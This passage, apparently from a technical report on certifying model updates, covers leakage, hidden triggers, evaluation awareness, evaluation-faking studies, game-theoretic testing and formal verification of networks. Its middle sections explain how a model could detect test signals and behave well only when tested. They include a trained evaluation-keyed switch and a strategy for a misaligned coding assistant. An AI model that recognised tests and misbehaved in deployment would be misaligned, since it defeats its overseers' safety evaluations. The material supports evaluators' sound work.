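For example, if the incumbent assigns probability 0.6 to its most likely answer and 0.3 to the next, a divergence below 0.045 cannot change the decision. Some correlation between the divergence and the decision is unsurprising, because both come from the same probabilities. Developers can still use the divergence as an easy check before using audit data on a candidate.

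### Training an update to stay inside its envelope

Usama and Qadir used this connection to reduce leakage. Their method, anchoring, penalises the model during training for diverging from the incumbent's answer probabilities on unlabelled questions, normally drawn from outside the envelope. For the policy update, it cut leakage from 21.8% to 1.6% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.7% on Llama, while the new filing rule worked as well as before.

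Without anchoring, none of the LoRA updates received a certificate, even at 5%. With anchoring, all six combinations of the two models and three updates received one, after between 200 and 1,750 questions. All six received one again after retraining, when tested on questions that the researchers had held back until the end. Usama and Qadir also tried training less, scaling the update down and penalising large parameter changes. These alternatives either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change.

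Anchoring also had drawbacks. On Qwen, it reduced the medical gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Updates to a third model, Mistral, did not reliably qualify for certificates. The anchoring questions also had to resemble the traffic in format, and ordinary chat text barely helped protect multiple-choice decisions.

An average can also hide concentrated damage. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 400 deliberately false facts. With anchoring, the update to Qwen changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its scope, but it changed about nine-tenths of those on questions about other entities similar to the edited ones. A shop that cares especially about questions on cleaning products should certify those questions separately, much as it would test a slice for non-inferiority.

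After the researchers applied four updates in sequence, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes differed from the original model's. With anchoring, 4.3% did. The certified limits on leakage add up across updates, as tolerances do.

### When a model disagrees with itself

Rounding can change a model's reply even at temperature 0, and the rounding depends partly on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. Usama and Qadir measured the effect by running the unchanged incumbent again with a different batch size. They use the term "self-disagreement floor" for the share of decisions that changed between runs.

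| What they compared | Unchanged model, new batches | Updates without anchoring | Anchored updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer letter | 0.7–0.95% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.6–5.2% |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | 0.3–1.0% | 1.4–2.1% | 1.2–1.9% |
| Final number in a maths problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat reply | 11.4–21.4% | 40.3–51.3% | 23.3–35.5% |

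The floor is highest for chat, where one changed token can alter the rest of a long reply. No update qualified for a chat certificate, even at a tolerance of 10%, and the unchanged model would have failed too. Another language model judged whether two replies differed in substance. The researchers did not check its error rate against human judgements, so some of the 11% to 21% may be the judge's mistakes.

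Every model should count as a refinement of itself. A comparison that requires the same reply on each run breaks this rule whenever a model's replies vary between runs, because the model can then fail against its own copy. To restore the rule, engineers have to treat batching effects as part of the model's randomness and compare the probabilities of replies instead of single replies.

Subtracting the floor from the observed disagreement can hide a harmful change. Suppose the incumbent gives reply A to some message 90% of the time and a different safe reply, B, 10% of the time. Two independent runs of the incumbent disagree with probability 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 18%, which is the floor. Suppose the candidate also gives A 90% of the time but replaces B with a harmful reply, C. A run of the candidate and a run of the incumbent then disagree with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. This is only one percentage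 point above the floor, even though a tenth of the candidate's replies to the message are harmful.

Low disagreement is still good evidence that two models are close, because the total variation distance between them is at most the rate at which their replies disagree. But with a disagreement floor of 21%, this bound cannot fall much below 21%, even for an exact copy. Showing that two chat assistants are equivalent within 1% therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

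The engineers can run both models with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. This removes the noise from batching, but an assistant that samples its replies will still vary its answers to the same prompt. The engineers can also record less about each reply, but they will miss finer differences. If they record only whether the assistant refused an unsafe request, the floor in these experiments falls to 1% or less. *The Instability of Safety* found refusals flipping far more often than this at temperature 0, so the engineers would have to measure the floor for their own assistant and prompts.

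## Models that behave differently outside the suite

All the calculations so far treat the probability of passing a test as fixed by the model and the test. De Nicola and Hennessy's theory makes the same assumption, since a process reacts only to the actions that an observer offers. A customer who sends the same messages as a tester would therefore get the same replies with the same probabilities.

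A clean result can still mislead the shop if customers often send a kind of message that testers rarely send, or if the assistant detects signs of testing and behaves better while they are present. Two single-author preprints from February 2026 prove theorems about what a tester cannot learn in these cases.

### Messages that testers hardly ever send

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model with a hidden switch, which certain inputs (triggers) turn on. The argument has four premises:

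- In testing, an input is a trigger with probability at most ε.
- In use, an input is a trigger with probability at least δ, which is larger than ε.
- On all other inputs, the model gives the same outputs as a safe model, with the same probabilities.
- The tester sees only outputs, and draws m inputs at random from the test distribution.

A model can switch behaviour outside the suite without anyone having planned it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Suppose the shop launches a phone app soon after testing, and the app adds a line naming the customer's phone to every message. Because of a small trial of the app, one test prompt in 100,000 contains such a line, but a fifth of customers' messages do. The line makes the candidate breach on half of the messages that contain it, and it breaches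 on no others. Its harm rate in use is therefore 10%, while a candidate unaffected by the line has a harm rate of zero.

Let L be the difference between the model's harm rates on triggers and on other inputs, which is 0.5 here. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the harm rate in use has, for at least one of the two models, an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof has four steps:

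1. On one random test input, the two models can differ only if the input is a trigger. The total variation distance between their results is therefore at most ε.
2. For m independent inputs, the overlap between the two models' results (1 minus their total variation distance) is at least (1 − ε)^m.
3. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two models the tester gets. Any guess about which one it is will be wrong with probability at least half the overlap.
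4. The two harm rates differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is out by at least δL/2. Multiplying this by the probability in step 3 gives the bound.

In the shop's example, (1 − ε)^m is 0.995 with 500 test prompts, so the bound is about 2.5 percentage points. The bound's constant could be twice as large, because the best estimate for a tester who has seen no triggers is 5%, halfway between the two harm rates, which is 5 points off for either model.

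By the rule of three, the tester needs about 3/ε, or 300,000, prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, which is 600 times the size of the shop's suite.

The general limit on how far a harm rate can rise when the mix of prompts changes is too loose to rule out the candidate's 10%, because the test prompts and the customers' messages are about 20 points apart in total variation distance. Srivastava's theorem implies that no better analysis of the same 500 results would settle the question.

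### Testers who choose their own questions

Red teams choose each question in the light of earlier replies, so they might find a trigger sooner than random sampling would. For his worst case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. Any new question then has probability ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chose it, and m questions find one with probability at most mε. The bound on the expected error becomes

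(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is far weaker than the earlier one because it contains ε instead of δ. Triggers scattered at random also make up, on average, a share ε of customers' messages, so they are no more common in use than in testing. If 1 in 100,000 messages is a trigger and the model always breaches on triggers, the bound is at most 2.5 in a million.

For a given number of questions, the bound is largest when ε = 1/(2m), where it equals L/(16m). With 500 questions, that is at most 0.0125 percentage points. A clean random sample of 500 customer messages already leaves room for a harm rate of 0.6%, so the adaptive bound adds little to what the shop knew. (The proof also needs customers' messages to range over many more inputs than the tester can try.)

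Srivastava acknowledges this limitation and writes that a large gap between testing and use has to come from a computational assumption. His third theorem therefore uses a trapdoor one-way function, which only people who know a secret can invert in a reasonable time. Whoever supplies the real inputs knows the secret and makes every input a trigger. A tester who doesn't know the secret and has no way to compute the function forwards has a negligible chance of producing a trigger. Cryptographers commonly assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

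A tester who sees only replies can face the same gap without any cryptography. Suppose the assistant breaches whenever a message contains a particular 20-digit number, and the shop's live system attaches that number to every message. A tester who tries a trillion numbers has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting it, however powerful the computer. The gap arises because real traffic contains something the testers don't know about.

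The trigger for different behaviour may not even be a secret. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and later rejected them. A firmware update had scheduled the change for several months after its release. The trigger in such cases is the date, which tests don't cover unless somebody thinks to change the clock.

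### Signs of a test

Santos-Grueiro considers a model whose replies depend on the conversation h and on a signal z, which is anything correlated with being in a test. The signal might be a stock phrase in the system prompt, unusually tidy formatting or an order database full of implausible names. The model need not use it deliberately, since a model that has learned too much from test-like text can depend on it.

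The indistinguishability set of a model under a suite contains every model that would produce the same records with the same probabilities. At best, then, a clean result places a candidate in the same set as some safe model. The theorem has three premises:

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of conversations.
- The class of possible models includes some whose replies depend on z.
- Two models in the class behave identically in the observed conversations and differently in others.

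Therefore, no test using only those conversations can distinguish the two models. The third premise contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro labels the theorem illustrative. The theorem is essentially the agreement argument about untested inputs.

However, the signal extends the same reasoning to two models that differ on the suite's own prompts once the signal is gone. Even if the shop could test every possible conversation, an assistant that reacted to a hidden "internal test" flag could pass them all and then breach in the same conversations with customers. The engineers can treat the flag as part of the input, which makes this an ordinary gap in coverage, but only if they know the flag exists.

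Santos-Grueiro illustrates the idea with two simulated agents that have to get past lava. In tests, the bridge always has visible guardrails, but in use it has them only half the time. The first agent always takes the safe path. The second takes it only when there are guardrails, and otherwise risks a short cut. Over 100,000 simulated episodes each, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time in testing, respectively. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

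He also shows that a language model can contain such a switch. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. With the original announcements, it chose the right label for every new prompt.

The switch depended heavily on how the announcements were worded. When he reworded them, the model gave a valid label in only a third of cases, and all but one of these was the label for evaluation. He reports that rewording the evaluation announcement reduced correct choices by 84 percentage points, but that figure includes reworded announcements of real use. For evaluation alone, 458 of 1,440 choices were correct, a drop of 68 points.

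The weaker the signal of whether a model is being tested or used, the less its average behaviour can differ between the two settings. Santos-Grueiro bounds the total variation distance between the model's average behaviour in testing and in use by √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the signal and the setting (how much one reveals about the other).

A simpler bound applies when tests and real conversations are equally common and no observer who sees everything the model sees could tell them apart with accuracy above a. The distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in real conversations is then at most 2a − 1, because a larger distance would let an observer exceed accuracy a just by watching the model's behaviour. For example, if a is 52.5%, the distance is at most five percentage points.

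This is a limit on average behaviour. If 1% of real conversations contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, the best possible accuracy in telling real conversations from tests is only about 50.5%, but the model can breach in every conversation that contains the sign.

### Looking inside the model

Both authors suggest giving evaluators access to the model's internals. Two models may give the same replies but compute them differently, so an evaluator who also records their internal activity may be able to distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can provide guarantees.

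Srivastava tries to calculate how much internal access would help. He assumes a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the switch is on. The probe's sensitivity is its chance of reporting a switch that is on, and its specificity is its chance of giving no report when the switch is off. The result requires an informative probe, for which

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

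is above zero. By his theorem, an evaluator can estimate the harm rate in use to within e, with probability at least 1 − η, from

(18 / (γ²e²)) ln(12/η)

samples of real use and the same number of test samples. For a probe with 90% sensitivity and specificity, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 1.5 million of each.

The result requires samples of real use, which undermines it as a reply to the passive bound. If the shop has those samples, it can score the assistant's replies to them. A standard bound of the same kind then requires only about 18,400 samples and no probe.

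The proof's formulas for correcting the probe's mistakes also wrongly leave out the share of inputs that are triggers. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers and the model breaches on exactly those inputs. The true harm rate is then 10%, but the published formulas give 1.2% for the 90% probe, even with unlimited data. Including the missing share corrects the formulas but does not make the probe any more necessary.

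A probe would be more useful if it could reveal a switch before the assistant is put to real use. To test the probe, the engineers need examples in which the switch is known to be on. They can plant a switch in a copy of the assistant as a positive control and check that the probe finds it. But a probe that finds planted switches might still miss one that arose during ordinary training.

### From possible models to likely ones

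Both theorems show that a harmful model could produce a clean result, but as both authors acknowledge, they don't show that developers are likely to train such a model. Santos-Grueiro answers that nobody can assume training favours simpler models without a switch, because about 1,500 examples and ordinary training methods were enough to create his. But his training rewarded the switch directly, so the demonstration shows that a language model can learn one and is little evidence of how often one appears without that reward.

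Some systems have developed such differences without anyone intending them. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by measuring it in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes. Similarly, a simulated robot hand trained on human approval learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it. Neither system needed to reason about tests, because selecting systems by their test results also favours those that do well only when tested.

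How common such models are before testing can matter more than the number of tests. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, a company initially gives its coding assistant a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has the goal of writing insecure code. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

Suppose instead that one misaligned assistant in ten never misbehaves in a test. After the same 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is about 9%. Almost all of that 9% comes from assistants that behave well only in tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

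Drawing tests from real use is a strong reply to Srivastava. If the shop samples 500 live messages after launching its app, about 100 contain the extra line, and the candidate breaches on about 50 of them. His passive bound then applies only to changes after sampling, such as the next version of the app.

Using real messages removes many signs of a test, but replaying a whole conversation can create new ones. The recorded customer was responding to the incumbent, so if the candidate replies differently, the customer's next message may not make sense. Ordinary traffic also rarely contains the dangerous situations that a safety evaluation needs to cover.

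The theorems would also fail for a restricted class of models. Santos-Grueiro accepts that evaluators could in principle identify a model they knew was too simple to use context, but no useful chat assistant is that simple. The shop can more easily restrict what the assistant receives. It can delete the line about the customer's phone, leave out the date, and use the same system prompt in testing and in use. The assistant cannot react to signals it doesn't receive, although the customers' own words may still reveal that they are real.

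### How models react to tests

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 17 open models of various sizes. They define evaluation faking as a model changing its behaviour on its own after recognising a possible evaluation, whether or not the change is strategic. They sent the models harmful requests with different amounts of information about the situation, and had another language model check the tested models' reasoning for mentions of an evaluation.

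The table gives results for five models on 313 requests that the researchers combined with a role-play attack. Each cell shows the share of safe replies, followed in brackets by the share of cases in which the model recognised an evaluation.

| Model | No information | Told about the evaluation | Recent test records in memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% (0%) | 5% (0%) | 8% (1%) |
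| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) |
| QwQ-32B | 9% (12%) | 40% (43%) | 58% (60%) |

The small model hardly reacted, while some of the larger ones became much safer. However, the biggest changes came after the researchers had described the evaluation and its possible consequences, or had filled the model's memory with test records and encouraged it to consider its situation. A model may treat such a description as a hint to be careful. Without any information about the evaluation, none of the 17 models recognised it in more than 12% of cases on these requests. Recognising a test also need not change a model's behaviour much. With test records in its memory, DeepSeek-R1 recognised an evaluation 92% of the time but gave a safe reply only 7% of the time.

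Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to make tests that models couldn't recognise. They had records of staff using the programming assistant Claude Code at the UK AI Security Institute, where they work. They summarised the tasks in those records and ran them in a simulated workplace, where another language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands. They then showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. Two of the models did worse than chance, and the third was right 62% of the time.

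If nobody could do better than 62%, the bound above would limit the difference in a model's average behaviour to 24 percentage points, which is far too loose for a safety claim. And 62% is only what one model achieved when asked. A better method might find more signs, and a model might react to a sign it cannot name.

The near-chance result also covers only ordinary programming tasks. The institute's main tests gave models a chance to sabotage AI safety research, and the three models could still tell these tests from real use when asked. The reason they gave was often that the situation was unusually sensitive.

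Souly and colleagues therefore separate awareness caused by an artificial environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce only the first kind. Suspicion caused by the task may do less damage, because a model that faced the same task in real use would probably be suspicious then too.

The researchers found no clear sabotage by those three models or by GPT-5, which they included in the sabotage tests but not in the classification tests. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught.

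They also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. With reasoning off, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never did so, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

To show that awareness of evaluation changes behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and observe the effect. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported such results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it had the opposite effect. He also reported that rates of awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.

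However, counting mentions of evaluation in a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable way to detect whether it is aware of being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, notes that outside reviewers reported such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and that Claude Mythos behaved as if aware without leaving any trace in its reasoning. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an experiment with 32,000 runs on six models, found that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of evaluation in the reasoning did. To find out whether their assistant reacts to tests, the shop's engineers should vary the signs of a test and compare its behaviour, as well as reading its reasoning.

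The effect of evaluation awareness also depends on the kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 study of the model Qwen3-32B, separates reasoning about a test of ability from reasoning about a test of limits. The model's rate of compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning identified the test as one of ability. Awareness can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer, and a single rate of awareness does not distinguish between the two kinds.

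*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, lists three remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested. Suppression complicates a release decision because engineers who alter the assistant's internal activity during a test are testing a different assistant from the one customers will use. They therefore also need to show that the alteration changed nothing else.

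### Aware, or always suspicious

In November 2026, an evaluation builder disputed the idea that frontier models can recognise tests well. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026) draws on six months of full-time work designing tests in which models can cheat for a higher score, and gives four observations:

- Models cheated even in environments that a person would find obviously artificial.
- Making the tests more realistic did not make models cheat much more often.
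- Adding obvious signs of a test did not make models cheat less, although these experiments were small.
- When the testers asked models afterwards what a task had been for, the models often mentioned alignment tests, but they did the same after ordinary programming benchmarks.

The post concludes that most current models are not aware of evaluation in any useful sense. It describes the models that cheat least, such as Claude Fable 5.2, as paranoid because they behave as if every task might be an alignment test. The author speculates that this behaviour comes from training on many hidden traps, some of them badly designed, where constant suspicion scores best.

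Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Fan and colleagues count a model as recognising an evaluation when it considers the possibility, even if it is mistaken. Santos-Grueiro requires the model's behaviour to depend on something correlated with being tested. A model that suspects a test 90% of the time, both in testing and in use, is highly aware by the first definition but not aware at all by the second, because its suspicion is not correlated with being tested.

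It would be fairly good for the shop if the assistant always treated every customer as a possible tester, because suspicion would then give it no reason to behave worse with customers than it did in the suite. Igor Ivanov, who builds tests for scheming, takes a similar view in an online comment. He wants models to be unable to tell tests from other conversations, and accepts suspicion in real use as a side effect.

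*Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* expresses reservations about this, because the model's belief that its tasks are alignment tests is false. A more capable successor might work out that most of them are not, and stop behaving well on those tasks. A certificate for the suspicious version would then be no evidence of how its successor behaves.

The post's observations also don't directly contradict Hobbhahn's experiments. The post reports that adding signs of a test to environments where models already cheated had no effect, while Hobbhahn reports effects on covert behaviour in other tests. Models may react to signs of a test in some kinds of task and ignore them in others, so the shop can't learn from either source whether its own assistant would react.

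### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should use game theory to check their reasoning about capable models. An ordinary statistical argument assumes that the model behaves badly at a fixed rate, whereas a game-theoretic one treats the model as choosing its behaviour according to what it can gain and what it can recognise. This is useful even if the model has no real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which people had programmed cars to detect a test and switch to a cleaner mode.

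In their simplest game, the evaluator tests one copy of the model and then decides whether to deploy another. A misaligned model gets 0 if the evaluator rejects it and 1 if it is deployed and takes the action it prefers. If the deployed copy can't tell whether it is in a test, it has to behave the same way in the test and in deployment. Game theorists say that such a model has imperfect recall, because it is as if it could not remember having already passed the test.

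Their coding assistant shows how much this matters. The company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. Suppose a misaligned assistant wants to write insecure code as often as possible in real use, and the tests catch every attempt. If it has to use the same rate q everywhere, the expected number of insecure programs in use is

10,000 × q × (1 − q)^1000.

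This is largest when q = 1/1001. The table compares that strategy with a fixed rate of 1% and with perfect recognition of tests.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Expected insecure programs in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaves in 1% of tasks, whatever the consequences | 0.004% | 0.004 |
| Chooses the best single rate, but can't recognise tests | 37% | 3.7 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |

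The company could reduce the 3.7 to about 0.37 by running ten times as many tests, but no number of extra tests would reduce the 10,000. When an assistant recognises every test, money is better spent on making the tests harder to recognise than on adding more.

Kovařík and colleagues present their games as basic illustrations, not accurate descriptions of real models. Nobody knows a real model's payoffs, and the evidence that models recognise tests is mixed. A game is still a useful check on an evaluator's argument because, to set one up, the evaluator must state what the model could gain and which signs of a test it could use.

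Besides testing the assistant, the company can check its work in real use. Suppose engineers do this and withdraw the assistant after the first insecure program they catch. If the checks catch each insecure program with probability at least one in ten, whatever happened before, the expected number of insecure programs is at most ten, even if the assistant recognises every test. The assistant could defeat this plan only by finding tasks that the engineers check less well.

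## Proving refinement from a model's parameters

Anyone who has a model's parameters can calculate limits on its outputs without running it on individual inputs. These limits can cover inputs that nobody has tested, whereas ordinary test results cover only the inputs tested. The model also can't detect that it is being tested, because the calculation doesn't require a conversation with it. But a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and the methods below have mostly handled networks much smaller than a chat assistant.

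### Interval bounds on a small network

Suppose the shop trains a tiny neural network to decide refunds, and wants it to grant every refund of up to £100 requested within 30 days. The inputs are the amount a, in hundreds of pounds, and the time since purchase d, in units of 30 days. For every valid request, a and d are therefore between 0 and 1. The network calculates

h₁ = max(0, a + d), h₂ = max(0, a − d), score = 3 − h₁ − h₂,

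and grants the refund if the score is at least 0.5. (The function max(0, z) is known as ReLU and is common in neural networks.)

Interval bound propagation carries a range of values through the network instead of a single value:

1. a + d is between 0 and 2, so h₁ is too.
2. a − d is between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

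This doesn't prove that the score is at least 0.5, but it doesn't disprove it either, because h₁ = 2 requires d = 1 and h₂ = 1 requires d = 0, which can't both be true. The engineers can get a better bound by splitting the range of d in half. If d is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ at most 1. If d is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the network grants every valid refund.

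For a whole layer with weight matrix W, an input box with centre x₀ and half-width ε becomes a box with half-width |W|ε and centre Wx₀ plus any constants. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the same calculation. The resulting ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so a successful proof is valid.

The bounds usually get looser as the network gets larger. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds could be quite weak for ordinary networks but became tight when networks were trained to tighten them. A developer who wants to prove something about a network may therefore have to plan for the proof during training.

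### Certifying a whole region of models

The same arithmetic works if the input is fixed and the parameters vary. For a request for £100 on day 30, a = d = 1. The hidden layer's four weights are 1 and 1 for h₁, and 1 and −1 for h₂. If each can change by up to r, then h₁ is at most 2 + 2r, h₂ is at most 2r, and the score is at least 1 − 4r. With r = 0.125, the score is at least 0.5, so every network with hidden weights in this range grants the refund.

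If further training changes the weights for h₁ to 1.4 and 1.2, the score falls to 0.4 and the network refuses the refund. The engineers can project the update into the box by replacing each of these weights with the nearest permitted value, 1.125. This raises the score to 0.75, and the network grants the refund again.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply this idea to trained networks. They write φ(θ, x, y) for a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with correct answer y. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of parameter space that contains the current parameters and satisfies

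E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

In the experiments, φ measures errors, so every model in the region has an error rate of at most δ on the original task. The algorithm searches for a large box with this property, using interval bounds to check the worst model in it. A developer can then train on any data with any method, as long as they project the result into the box.

If there are several earlier tasks, the developer uses the intersection of their regions. Unlike tolerances, the permitted losses don't add up over a series of updates, because every later model must stay in the same region. However, each new task can shrink the region and leave less room for learning.

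**The specification uses a finite data set.** The proof covers infinitely many models, but only on a sample of N examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a statistical correction to extend the result to new examples. For an error rate and a confidence level of 1 − β, the correction is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), or 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence. If the certified error rate on those examples is 10%, the error rate on the distribution they came from is at most 13.9%, with 95% confidence.

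This correction assumes that the sample did not influence the choice of region. The paper says the examples are held out during training, but its pseudocode uses one data set both to train the first model and to find the region. A developer who wants the statistical guarantee should certify the finished region on fresh data.

Unlike an average, the certificate identifies specific examples on which no permitted update can cause a negative flip. It counts an example as correct only if the interval bounds show that every model in the region gets it right. Permitted updates can still cause negative flips on other examples.

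The experiments varied in how much of the model could change:

| Model | What later updates could change | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers | the whole network | accuracy on earlier pairs of digits |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | the final classifier | accuracy on earlier pairs of image classes |
| Classifiers of hate speech that use text representations from language models | a linear layer | balanced accuracy on the first collection of comments |
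| Classifiers of sentiment built in the same way | a linear layer | balanced accuracy on English texts |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. In many of these experiments, the new method performed about as well as standard ways of preventing forgetting and gave useful lower limits on accuracy on the old tasks. According to the paper, the method can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models, but the experiments didn't test this by changing a language model's own parameters, which stayed frozen.

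A certified region can also prevent useful learning. In one test with digits, the basic method left accuracy on the second task at 20%. Average accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the second task to decide which 82.5% of the parameters to freeze. In deep networks, the search tends to allow almost no change in the early layers, because small changes there widen the bounds in every later layer.

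### Bounding the gap between two networks

Developers who already have a candidate can instead try to bound its difference from the incumbent. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, call this differential verification. For networks f and f′ and a region X of inputs, the aim is to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

Calculating a separate output range for each network gives loose bounds on the difference between their outputs. In one example, the networks compute 2.1x and 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Subtracting the separate ranges gives a difference between −4.1 and 4.1, but the actual difference is 0.1x, which is between −0.1 and 0.1. The separate calculation ignores the fact that both networks receive the same x.

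Differential verification keeps track of the difference at every layer. If the incumbent's values before a layer are x, the candidate's are x′, and their weights are W and W′, then

Wx − W′x′ = (W − W′)x + W′(x − x′).

The first term is the new difference introduced by the layer's weights, and the second carries forward the difference from earlier layers. Both are small when the networks are similar.

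Suppose a candidate for the refund network uses 1.1a + d instead of a + d in h₁. For valid requests, this raises h₁ by at most 0.1, so the candidate's score is at most 0.1 below the incumbent's. Splitting the range of d into quarters raises the incumbent's proven minimum score from 0.5 to 0.75. The candidate therefore scores at least 0.65 on valid requests, so it also grants every valid refund. The engineers have reused the incumbent's proof to show that the candidate refines the specification.

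Paulsen and colleagues also tested whether verification tools could prove that a network was equivalent to itself. One earlier tool couldn't, and another ran out of time after several hours, while ReluDiff took less than a second. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, while none of the other tools proved more than 413.

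A later tool, *NeuroDiff* (2020), improves the bounds by approximating the differences more finely, and *DiffRNN* (2020) handles recurrent networks, which process sequences. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify a compressed version. Reusing the proof worked better when compression reduced the precision of the parameters than when it removed parts of the network.

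Models with close scores can still make different decisions when two options are nearly tied. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. It also reports that tracking differences between the networks didn't help with this problem.

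The verification tool VeryDiff therefore requires agreement only where the incumbent is confident. If the incumbent's confidence in a class is at least 0.9, that class leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in the scores before softmax. A candidate whose scores all stay within 1 of the incumbent's must then choose the same class, because the lead can shrink by at most 2. On networks for classifying particle collisions, VeryDiff certified 77 claims of such agreement, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. Some guarantees, however, applied only where the incumbent's confidence was at least 0.9999999.

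In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) compared image classifiers with pruned versions of themselves. These pairs are among the largest with published results. The classifiers have five layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 23 million weights. After 1% pruning, they used NeuroDiff to prove that the original and pruned classifiers' outputs stayed within 0.015 of each other when 30 chosen pixels varied by up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. SimCert extended the range to 0.50 by allowing exceptions on 0.01% of inputs.

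That relaxation brings the claim closer to what random testing can support. If the shop can draw inputs from the same distribution, about 30,000 of them without an exception support a 0.01% limit with 95% confidence. SimCert's calculation has no sampling error, but its bounds can be loose. In an illustrative example in the preprint, they guarantee similarity for only 23.6% of inputs, although the same linear limits on the difference imply at least 77.8%. (The preprint reports an 11.3% improvement over an older method's 13.9%. The gain is actually 9.7 percentage points, or about 70%.)

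SimCert does not yet cover transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same large model in different software frameworks. A proof that two implementations are equivalent could help the shop move an assistant to new software, but it doesn't compare two assistants with different training.

### Exact bounds for one prompt

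For language models, proofs about a single prompt are much more practical. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate limits on the probability that a model's reply satisfies a fixed rule. Their program explores a tree of possible replies:

1. It takes the most probable reply that it has not yet dealt with.
2. If the reply is unfinished, it calculates the probability of every possible next token. If the reply is finished, it applies the rule.
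3. It adds up the probabilities of the replies that pass, those that fail and those still unresolved.

If passing replies have a total probability of 0.90, failing replies 0.02 and unresolved replies 0.08, the model passes with probability between 0.90 and 0.98. The method of Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on harm, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Having both an upper and a lower bound makes it possible to show either.

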